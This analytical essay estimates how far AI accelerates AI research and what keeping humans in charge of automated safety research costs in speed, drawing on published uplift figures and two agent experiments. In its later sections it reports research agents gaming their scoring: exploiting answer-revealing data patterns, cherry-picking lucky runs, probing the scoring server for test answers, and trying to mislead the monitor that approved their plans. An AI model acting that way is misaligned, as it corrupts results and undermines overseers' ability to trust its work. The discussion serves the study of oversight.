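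Google judged the overall pace by an internal index of its models' capabilities. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. The index is a more direct measure of research speedup than any count of code, but it reacts slowly. Much of the research behind a model released in October was presumably done months earlier, when AI contributed less to the code. The trend up to Argon is therefore weak evidence about the effect of September's level of automation.

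Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more dramatic account in a Financial Times interview published on November 29. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their faster release. AI now helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs by itself, and he said that Google would keep human oversight. The headline of the interview's Arabic version, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), goes further and translates roughly as "DeepMind: our AI models are developing themselves".

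Both accounts can be true. By the time of the interview, Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, three of them after Argon. AI could have helped to produce more versions without making each one a bigger advance. AI could also be a major factor in progress that stays on trend, if progress would otherwise have slowed as the easier improvements ran out. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much AI contributed, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, which could also explain some of the gains. The October report is better evidence about speed because it compares progress with an earlier trend.

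Both companies also have reasons to favor a particular answer. In a safety document, it is easier to argue that a model is fit to release if AI has not greatly accelerated research. A chief executive speaking to a business newspaper has more to gain from describing rapid self-improvement. Anthropic has reported a fourfold gain in output and also said that overall progress was far from doubling, sometimes in the same document.

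### Why the figures are so far apart

The figures use different units and baselines, and they treat additional work differently:

| Figure | What it counts | Compared with | Does work done only because of AI count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (Anthropic staff, 2025) | Own productivity, self-reported | Working without Claude | Unclear |
| 1.67 (Anthropic engineers) | Merged pull requests | Before Claude Code | Yes |
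| 4 (Anthropic researchers, 2026) | Own output, self-reported | Working without any AI | No, if people followed the definition |
| 8 (Anthropic engineers, 2026) | Merged lines of code | 2024 | Yes |
| 3 (METR, speed) | Time for current tasks, self-reported | Working without AI | Yes |
| 1.4 to 2 (METR, value) | Value of own work, self-reported | Working without AI | Only for what it is worth |
| No significant change (Google) | Progress in AI capabilities | Google's earlier trend | Only if it improves the models |

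A hypothetical example shows how an eightfold increase in code could accompany a small increase in progress. An engineer spends half the day on code and half on design, meetings and reading. With agents, the engineer merges eight times as many lines in the same number of hours. The agents use twice as many lines as the engineer would have for the same job, so the engineer's coding output is four times as high. Output from the other half of the day stays the same. If the value of the work is the square root of the product of coding output and other output, as in METR's example of documents and pull requests, it doubles. If everyone at the company has the same gain, and it equals a serial labor acceleration of 2, Greenblatt's formula with an exponent of 0.55 gives overall progress about 1.3 times as fast.

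Some of the answers are probably wrong, since most rely on people imagining a month without tools they use every day. The example also leaves out differences between jobs. An engineer who writes code all day would gain more than a researcher who spends most of the week deciding what to test.

### Why none of them isolates human direction

Every figure compares work done with AI to work done with less AI or none. Even an exact figure for uplift wouldn't show how long the same work would take if it were fully automated.

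Google's 88% is the share of changes that involve a person, so it doesn't measure how much human direction slows the work. Suppose 100 changes have to be made one after another, each taking an agent an hour, and 88 of them need a person. If each of the 88 waits five minutes for that person, the work takes about seven hours longer, or 1.07 times as long. If each waits five hours, it takes 5.4 times as long. Both figures assume that the agents could have made the same changes equally well without help. A person may have been involved because the agent was stuck or because company policy required it, and the 88% doesn't separate these cases.

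A steady capability trend doesn't settle the matter either. Newman, Khan and colleagues, in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, note that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Google's figures can support either view. Imagine three companies whose progress has stayed on the same steady trend although AI writes nearly all their code:

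| What holds progress back | If the company removed the human steps | Speed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finished experiments wait for people to choose the next ones | Progress would be twice as fast | 2 |
| Every chip is already busy with experiments | Progress would stay the same | 1 |
| Agents choose poor experiments without guidance | Progress would be half as fast | 0.5 |

Real companies probably have some of each problem. Google's explanation for Argon's above-trend score suggests computing power matters there, although more chips could help even if people were also slowing the company down. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, which fits the first row, but gives no estimate of the delay. It also says employees now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, but doesn't say whether it is short of people to direct the work or chips to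 run it.

The third row is becoming less likely for some kinds of work. Anthropic reports that 76% of Claude Code sessions on its most open-ended tasks succeeded without correction in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and changes in the mix of tasks can affect the figure. A person also chose the task in each session, so the figure can't show what agents would achieve if they chose their own.

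## Why faster researchers do not mean equally faster research

The typical Anthropic engineer merges about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but that doesn't make the company's research eight times as fast. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, and research also needs computing power, which is in short supply. Both limits reduce how much AI speeds up research, and the shortage of computing power also reduces how much human direction slows it down.

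### From code to a researcher's output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much an eightfold increase in code raises a researcher's whole output. Kwa treats that output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version,

output = code^b × (other work)^(1 − b),

where b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, researcher uplift is

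U = M^b.

With M = 8 and half of the time spent coding, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked, but is quite unsure about it. Uplift would be 1.9 if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

Another assumption turns out to matter much less. The formula fixes how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. At 0, code is useless without a matching amount of other work, and at higher values it replaces other work more easily. Kwa tried a range of values, assuming that researchers divide their time to get the most research done:

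| Elasticity | Coding speed per hour | Time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimated uplift is about the same whether code is a good or poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend the time they save on other work and code for only a small part of the day. To merge eight times as much code, they must then be coding extremely fast, which frees up a lot of time. If it is a good substitute, they code for most of the day, so a modest gain in coding speed is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

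This is partly luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. If code output had risen thirtyfold, the same model would give an uplift of 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 at an elasticity of 2. The method will become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

An elasticity of 0 doesn't fit the data. Researchers who stopped coding entirely could at most double their other work, so at that elasticity they would need at most twice as much code.

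AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code that an important result depends on. When Kwa assumed a much smaller speedup for high-stakes code, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7, depending on how much coding time went to low-stakes work before AI.

### When eight times the code is worth much less

In the simple formula, uplift is below 2 if the real increase in code is less than fourfold. For that to be the case, more than half of the new code would have to be padding or nearly worthless.

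Some of the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code per person is probably wordiness. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers worked on tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a shaky central estimate. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, and an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1 if AI also helps less with high-stakes code. But Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then more than tripled within two quarters. The newer models don't seem to be much wordier than their predecessors.

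Researchers also have AI write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Researchers may also spend more time coding than is good for their research because it has become more fun.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but Kwa says that others at METR disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but objects to updating so much on one measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. The AI Futures Project cites a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7 for all AI research labor, and its member Daniel Kokotajlo puts the speedup for coding alone at 2.

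Kwa may also have underestimated the uplift by assuming that AI helps only with code. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

### From researchers to research progress

Researchers who work 2.8 times as fast soon find that their experiments are waiting for chips. The rule of thumb in Greenblatt's Redwood Research post takes this into account:

research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

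Labor here means serial labor acceleration, and compute means computing power for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles research speed. Doubling labor alone makes research 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast. Faster researchers still help when compute is scarce, because they can plan experiments better, catch bugs sooner and stop unpromising runs.

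The rule implies that Kwa's uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, so an uplift above 2 is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that its overall progress was well short of doubling. Kwa calculates that research would go twice as fast at an uplift of about 3.5. Greenblatt's figure is higher, at 5.3, because it includes progress from larger training runs. On that broader measure, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

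Kwa doesn't find this very reassuring. Compute is tripling every year, which by the same rule makes research about 1.6 times as fast even if nobody works any faster.

### How scarce compute shrinks the speed cost

The rule can also compare human direction with full automation. Suppose people directing AI get 3 times as much effective labor as they would without it, while AI working alone would provide 10 times as much. If only labor mattered, the speed cost would be 10/3, or about 3.3. With the same compute in both cases, it is

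(10/3)^0.55 ≈ 1.9.

A research program that AI could finish in 100 days takes 194 days under human direction instead of 333. The automated researchers lose much of their advantage because they also have to wait for experiments to run.

The speed cost changes considerably within Greenblatt's range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the labor exponent. The higher the exponent, the less compute limits the research:

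| Labor exponent | Speed cost in this case | Days under human direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 144 |
| 0.55 | 1.9 | 194 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 232 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 296 |
| 1 (compute doesn't matter) | 3.3 | 333 |

A company could also make up the difference with more chips. At an exponent of 0.55, the directed team would need about 4.4 times as much compute to keep pace with the automated one. At the current rate of growth, compute increases by that much in about 16 months.

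The assumption that both teams have equal compute is probably wrong, and the error could go in either direction. If human delays leave chips idle a fifth of the time, the human-directed team effectively has 80% of the compute, and the speed cost rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But running AI researchers also takes chips. If the fully automated team uses 30% of its chips to run agents and the human-directed team uses 10%, the automated team has fewer left for experiments, and the speed cost falls to about 1.7.

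The second effect is growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Does safety research have more to lose?

Much safety research uses small models, or runs existing models without training new ones, so it may depend less on compute than capabilities research, which tries to make models more powerful. If its labor exponent is 0.9, the slowdown from human direction in the table is 3.0, compared with 1.9 at Greenblatt's 0.55. The same rule about human approval would then slow safety research more than the capabilities research it is supposed to keep up with.

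Waiting for human decisions also slows a project more when its experiments are short. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments in a row, and after each one except the last, the agents wait six hours for a person to read the result and choose the next. The waits add 114 hours. If each experiment takes two hours on a small model, the project takes 154 hours instead of 40, about 3.9 times as long. If each is a five-day training run, the same waits lengthen the project by less than 5%.

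If labor matters more in safety research than in other fields, safety researchers also gain more from AI while they remain in charge. At an exponent of 0.9, tripling labor makes directed research 2.7 times as fast as it was without AI, compared with 1.8 times at 0.55. Safety research can therefore lose more speed by keeping humans in charge than a field with a lower exponent does, and still be catching up with that field.

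Nobody seems to have estimated the exponent for safety research, and it surely differs between kinds of work. Theoretical work needs hardly any compute, while interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can need an enormous amount if researchers try to catalog everything a large model represents. Small models may also be too weak to show the behavior that worries people, such as hiding sabotage, in which case a team can't learn much about that behavior by studying them.

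The main limit might be something other than labor or compute. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes that more capable AI will by itself speed up alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. If the paper is right, the labor exponent in alignment research could be low even with plenty of compute.

### A company with one week to do its research

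The exponents are guesses, but a thought experiment offers one way to test them. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine three companies that each get the same total compute to improve their algorithms:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
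| Their ability | Median at a leading company | Mixed, including some of the best | Like the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, which gives them 50 years of working time per calendar year. Most people would expect SlowCorp to do badly, despite its many chips. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of a year. If losing that much labor slows research this much, gaining a similar amount should speed it up about as much, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

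In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version of the same intuition. They expect AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked a tenth as fast.

Greenblatt's rule fits this guess fairly well. If having 50 times as many researchers is worth only as much as having everyone work five times as fast, then adding the 50-fold speedup gives 250 times as much labor. With an exponent of 0.55, progress would be about 21 times as fast, compared with 5 times for an exponent of 0.3 and 48 times for 0.7. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the rule and the guess come from the same person, the calculation ignores differences in ability, and a 250-fold increase is far outside the range where Greenblatt trusts the rule.

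The comparison with SlowCorp may also be unfair. A normal training run takes longer than a week, so SlowCorp couldn't finish one. If it had always had many chips and little time, it would have found ways to train models faster and automated its experiments long ago. Some of its trouble comes from the sudden change, and that part is weak evidence of how much extra labor would help a company that had time to adapt.

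Greenblatt and Lifland also respond to the doubt that returns to labor might happen to run out just above today's level. They ask readers to imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people. The aliens could have the same doubt about their own level, and they would be wrong if people get much more out of the same compute. Without a specific reason to think today's level is special, it seems odd to expect large losses below it and only small gains above it.

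The speed cost of keeping humans in charge is how many times faster AI would do the research alone than under human direction. If AI alone were 20 times as fast as people alone, and people directing the same AI systems were three times as fast as people alone, the speed cost would be a factor of about 7, not 20.

### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews in which five current or former researchers at leading AI companies were asked about a similar scenario. Each employee would have 30 digital copies who were just as skilled and thought 30 times as fast. The copies would run on additional chips, and compute for experiments and training would keep growing as usual.

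Most of the five named the time and compute that experiments need as the main limit. One said that experiments were already waiting in a backlog for chips. Their estimates of overall progress were far apart. The last column below shows what labor exponent each estimate implies if only the 30-fold speed counts:

| Researcher | Normal time → time with the copies | Speedup | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
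| 1 | 3 years → 2 years | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 5 years → 18 months | 3.3 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 60 years → 3 years | 20 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 years → 0.3 years | 10 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 years → 1 year | 3 | 0.32 |

The median of 0.35 is near the bottom of Greenblatt's range. It rises to about 0.44 if a third of progress comes from larger training runs that the copies can't speed up. Counting the number of copies as well as their speed would lower it. The median is weak evidence because it comes from five people recruited through the interviewers' own contacts, but the interviews don't support an exponent well above 0.55 for capabilities research.

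The interviews also give some support to the idea that small-model work has more to gain. Researchers said small experiments would benefit more than large ones because the time needed to write the code is usually what limits them. They disagreed about how often small experiments can replace large ones. When asked how much faster experiments would go if AI ran them at smaller scales wherever possible, they gave answers ranging from 5% to tenfold. Some methods work only on large models. Training with human feedback, for example, might not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-4.

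### When more agents repeat each other's work

Full automation makes it possible to use vastly more researchers at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that extra researchers help only if someone can split the problem into different useful parts and combine the results, since two teams that make the same discovery contribute no more than one. Trammell therefore rejects the assumption in most models that more researchers always help.

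Trammell, who leads economics research at Epoch AI, identifies two limits on the speed of AI research. First, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so adding chips allows more series of experiments but doesn't shorten any one series. Second, agents have to share what they learn and avoid all trying the same thing, which is difficult when they are copies of one model with the same biases. Faster chips can ease the first limit by shortening each series, and better coordination tools can ease the second by letting a project use more agents.

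In the case with 3 and 10 times as much labor, suppose half of what the automated agents do repeats other agents' work. Their labor then counts as 5 times as much instead of 10, and the speed cost falls from 1.9 to 1.3. A person could help here by noticing that ten agents are testing the same idea and redirecting nine of them. But when experiments must happen in order, each human delay is harder to avoid because the company can't make up for it by adding agents.

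Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and other resources has so far usually held progress back more than limits on dividing and coordinating research, because ways of dividing and coordinating it have improved quickly enough. But hardly anyone has studied how fast those limits can change. One proposed experiment is to give increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Running it with and without a person in charge would also show how much human coordination is worth.

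### How little the data show

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the most direct attempt to measure how well labor can replace compute in AI research, and they got two opposite answers. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and they looked at how strongly the companies shifted from hiring people to using chips. One answer was an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that labor and compute replace each other easily.

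But leading models have also grown, and an experiment at close to full scale now needs far more compute than it used to. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of these experiments a company could run, rather than its raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, more researchers would add nothing unless they could also run more large experiments.

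The two answers have very different implications for human direction. The table applies both to the same case, with labor at 3 under human direction and 10 under full automation, fixed compute, and weights of 0.55 and 0.45 as in Greenblatt's rule. It also includes a row for 0.5 for comparison.

| Elasticity | Research speed, human direction | Research speed, full automation | Speed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
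| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's rule) | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 2.58 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 2.5 |

At an elasticity of 0, human direction doesn't slow research at all, provided that people keep the chips in use. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the simpler version of their analysis were correct, adding the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the result. The change counts against the simpler version's estimate of 2.58, but they don't claim to know which version is right.

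They had only 27 data points, one for each company and year, and filled in many of the salaries from job postings and similar sources. They also assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of training. A constant error in the assumed ratio wouldn't affect the result, but a change in the true ratio over the years could.

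Another method estimates the exponents from budgets. If a company spends its money as efficiently as possible, each input's exponent equals that input's share of spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for labor because salaries and other labor costs make up about 70% of research spending in general. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. In the example, a labor exponent of 0.7 gives a speed cost of 2.3, and one third gives 1.5. Neither share describes a leading AI company's research budget today, and there is no public data on how much of that budget goes to running AI researchers. If a company misjudges what helps its research, exponents based on its spending will also be wrong.

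A better test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and compute, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Companies could ask the managers of their safety teams the same question. If a manager expected twice the researchers to make 1.9 times the progress with the same compute, the labor exponent for that team would be about 0.93, and the speed cost in the example would be about 3.

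## Safety research with and without human direction

Twice in 2026, Anthropic let teams of AI agents work on alignment problems for days without a person choosing each step, then compared their results with those of human researchers. The agents scored higher both times. No other published work seems to come closer to measuring how much human direction slows safety research, but people had picked the problems and built the tests beforehand, and neither experiment timed that work.

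### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model labels examples and a larger, more capable model learns from those labels even though many are wrong. The small model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies was better.

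The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the large model reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. If the large model reaches 65% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered 0.25 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days. Each had its own workspace, could read the others' findings and code, and could send predictions to a server for scoring. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including model training.

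The agents had several advantages over the two researchers. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so their score of 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test data and is probably somewhat too high.

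The best method also worked on other tasks, so its gain wasn't only luck on one test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it recovered 0.94 of the gap on math problems and 0.47 on coding problems, after some tuning but no change to the method. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on math but made the student worse at coding.

The attempt to use the agents' work on a production model failed. One method, applied to Claude Sonnet 4, improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's announcement both describe this method as the agents' best, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a different one, which had scored 0.78. They suspect it failed because they drew out the model's preferences too crudely. One failed transfer is weak evidence about the other methods, but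 it does mean that the five days produced a high score on small models rather than something Anthropic could use.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. Some noticed patterns in the math and coding data that revealed the right answers, so they could ignore the teacher. Others kept the luckiest of many training runs or used the scoring server to work out test answers. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. When they patched the setup, the agents found new tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

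### Ten alignment failures

In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described an agent that reduced safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. A broader experiment in August, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), included a human comparison. It gave ten failures to teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The failures included deception, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), and sycophancy, in which a model drops a correct answer to agree with the user.

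An agent proposed a way to train the failure out of a small model. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours. Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated what share of the gap the method closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, and one that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark scores zero.

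For the human side, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each. They could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then built and scored the methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures:

| Failure | Human ideas | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Hours until the agents passed the best human idea |
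|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 67% | 14.5 |
| Deception | 6 | 82% | 9.7 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 26% | 7.4 |
| Social bias | 4 | 60% | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 41% | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 79% | 2.8 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 96% | 0.0 |

The agent teams took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 10.9. On three of the seven failures, they had little to beat. Every human idea for social bias and reward hacking scored zero, and the only one for power seeking damaged the model's general abilities too much to qualify. On the other four, the average was 8.6 hours. So a team of agents took about as long to beat the best human idea as a researcher was given to write one. These times start at the team's first proposal and exclude the earlier literature survey by four other agents.

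The difference in cost is much clearer. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour, so an eight-hour idea cost $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour in fees for running Claude, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130. At April's rate of $22 an hour, which includes training, they would cost about $700.

The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people submitted between one and seven ideas per failure and never saw a score. On deception, the best human idea and the winning agent's method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question, and they differed mainly in their refinements. At least on that failure, the agents' lead may come more from repeated testing than from better ideas.

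Most of the gains held up on other tests. The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although Anthropic announced that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. The check for side effects missed these drops because it could reliably detect only losses of about 11 to 13 points or more. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a later version of the paper, drops "reliably" from the title and describes capabilities as "largely" preserved.

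The August experiment was also closer to production than April's. Over about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on that data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the agent chose the best of more than 50 attempts using the same kind of simulated conversations that were used to measure the 65%. The comparison also covers only ten failures, while full alignment training must address many more.

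Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating and excluded them. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In the rest, agents imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. A few runs involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure.

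The true rate could be higher, since AI monitors did the detecting. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and several universities, tested whether eight AI models could pick out the exact commands involved in cheating. It used 169 records of research runs that contained cheating, most of it planted. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Finding the exact commands is harder than deciding whether a run contains any cheating, so the result doesn't give an error rate for the August monitors.

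### Do human starting directions help?

In April, giving each agent a different starting direction helped a lot, even though the directions were deliberately vague. For example, one agent was to use interpretability tools, and another was to change the weight given to each training example. Nine agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and scored below 0.7, almost three times the human score.

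More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. When they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing, they couldn't run a quick check before committing to a full experiment. They also did much worse when given a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, partly because many of the ideas sounded good but didn't work. Wen and colleagues saw both effects during development but didn't confirm them at full scale.

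In August, Chen and colleagues found that agents reached similar scores whether or not they started from a human idea. They gave agents one human idea in each of 30 runs and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Agents given an idea had to try it properly before they could change or abandon it.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether several human ideas would work better than one. On jailbreaks, they ran seven teams with no human idea, seven with one shared idea and seven with a different idea for each of the five agents. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference could be chance. Giving each agent a different idea did broaden the search at first. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families, and the teams with different ideas began with the equivalent of 3.7 equally used families, compared with 2.8 for teams with a shared idea.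 That difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and later in the runs all three kinds of team were down to about 1.3 families.

The April and August findings conflict less than they seem to. The directions that helped in April were vague and led the agents to try different approaches, while those in August were complete methods, more like the ready-made ideas that had hurt in April. The August agents could also choose approaches from a literature survey. In a single test on sycophancy, removing the survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, so it may have served some of the same purpose as April's assigned directions. Settling on one approach also seems to have done little harm in August, since teams that explored more widely didn't score higher.

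Other explanations are possible. The August agents ran on a newer model, and Wen and colleagues compared only one team with directions to one without, so luck may have played a part. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Even if the April benefit is real, a person may not have to supply the directions, since software could hand out a list of vague ones.

### What keeps the results from being a speed cost

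Both experiments mainly compare people with agents. That is the whole gain from people alone to AI alone, which combines uplift with the speed cost. To separate the two, Anthropic would have needed a group of people who directed the same agents toward the same score, as in the three-team trial that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose. Even as a comparison of people with agents, the results have several problems:

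- People in the August experiment couldn't test or revise their ideas. In April they could, but they only tuned existing methods.
- The teams and hours were unequal. Two researchers faced nine agents in April, and in August a researcher with eight hours faced five agents with up to 48.
- The two sides never reached the same quality. The researchers stopped at 0.23, so nobody knows how long they would have needed to reach 0.97.
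- Neither experiment counted the time people spent choosing problems, building tests and checking the agents' work.

Chen and colleagues present their result as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. They don't treat it as a direct comparison either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which sorts such studies by how they judge results, describes April's human comparison as "bounded".

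Comparing the 60 runs with and without a human idea comes closer to measuring a speed cost, but only for a very light form of direction. If a team waited eight hours for a researcher to write an idea and then did exactly as well as a team without one, a 48-hour run would take 56 hours, a speed cost of 1.17. If the team needed only 6.4 hours to reach its target, the total would be 14.4 hours, a speed cost of 2.25. The delay would be smaller if the researcher wrote the idea while other agents surveyed the literature.

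Closer direction would have taken much more time. The five agents tried about 150 methods in total, or about 30 each. If an agent had waited six hours for a person to pick each method after the first, a 48-hour run would have taken 222 hours, or 4.6 times as long. Those waits might have helped very little, because the agent could already tell from the score what had worked.

### Who builds the tests

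The agents could work without a person during a run because people had already decided what counted as success. In August, Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every benchmark they considered, or 200 to 300 items for the four to six benchmarks per failure. The paper doesn't say how long this took, but at an assumed two minutes per item, it would take about seven to ten hours per failure. That is longer than the average of 6.4 hours the agents needed to beat the best human idea, and it excludes time spent inspecting rejected benchmarks, choosing models to train and building the scoring system. Later runs can reuse a test, so the human time per run falls, at least until models become too good for the test to distinguish between methods.

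The choice of tests also affects whether the result is useful. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On three other benchmarks, it closed 69% of the gap on one, closed 2% on another, and made the model worse on the third. In a larger test on jailbreaks, three teams each had a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark but made almost no progress, on average, on the ones they hadn't seen. A company that measured only how fast scores rose on the teams' own benchmarks would have counted these runs as successes.

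Agents can build tests too, but the attempts so far have needed human help. *RSI-Forge* (2026) used automation to turn published papers into automatically scored research tasks. Most of the tasks it accepted first needed repairs, for example because the instructions were wrong or the checks could miss failures. Human experts and AI judges disagreed about the quality of the tasks, so the paper recommends expert review of selected ones.

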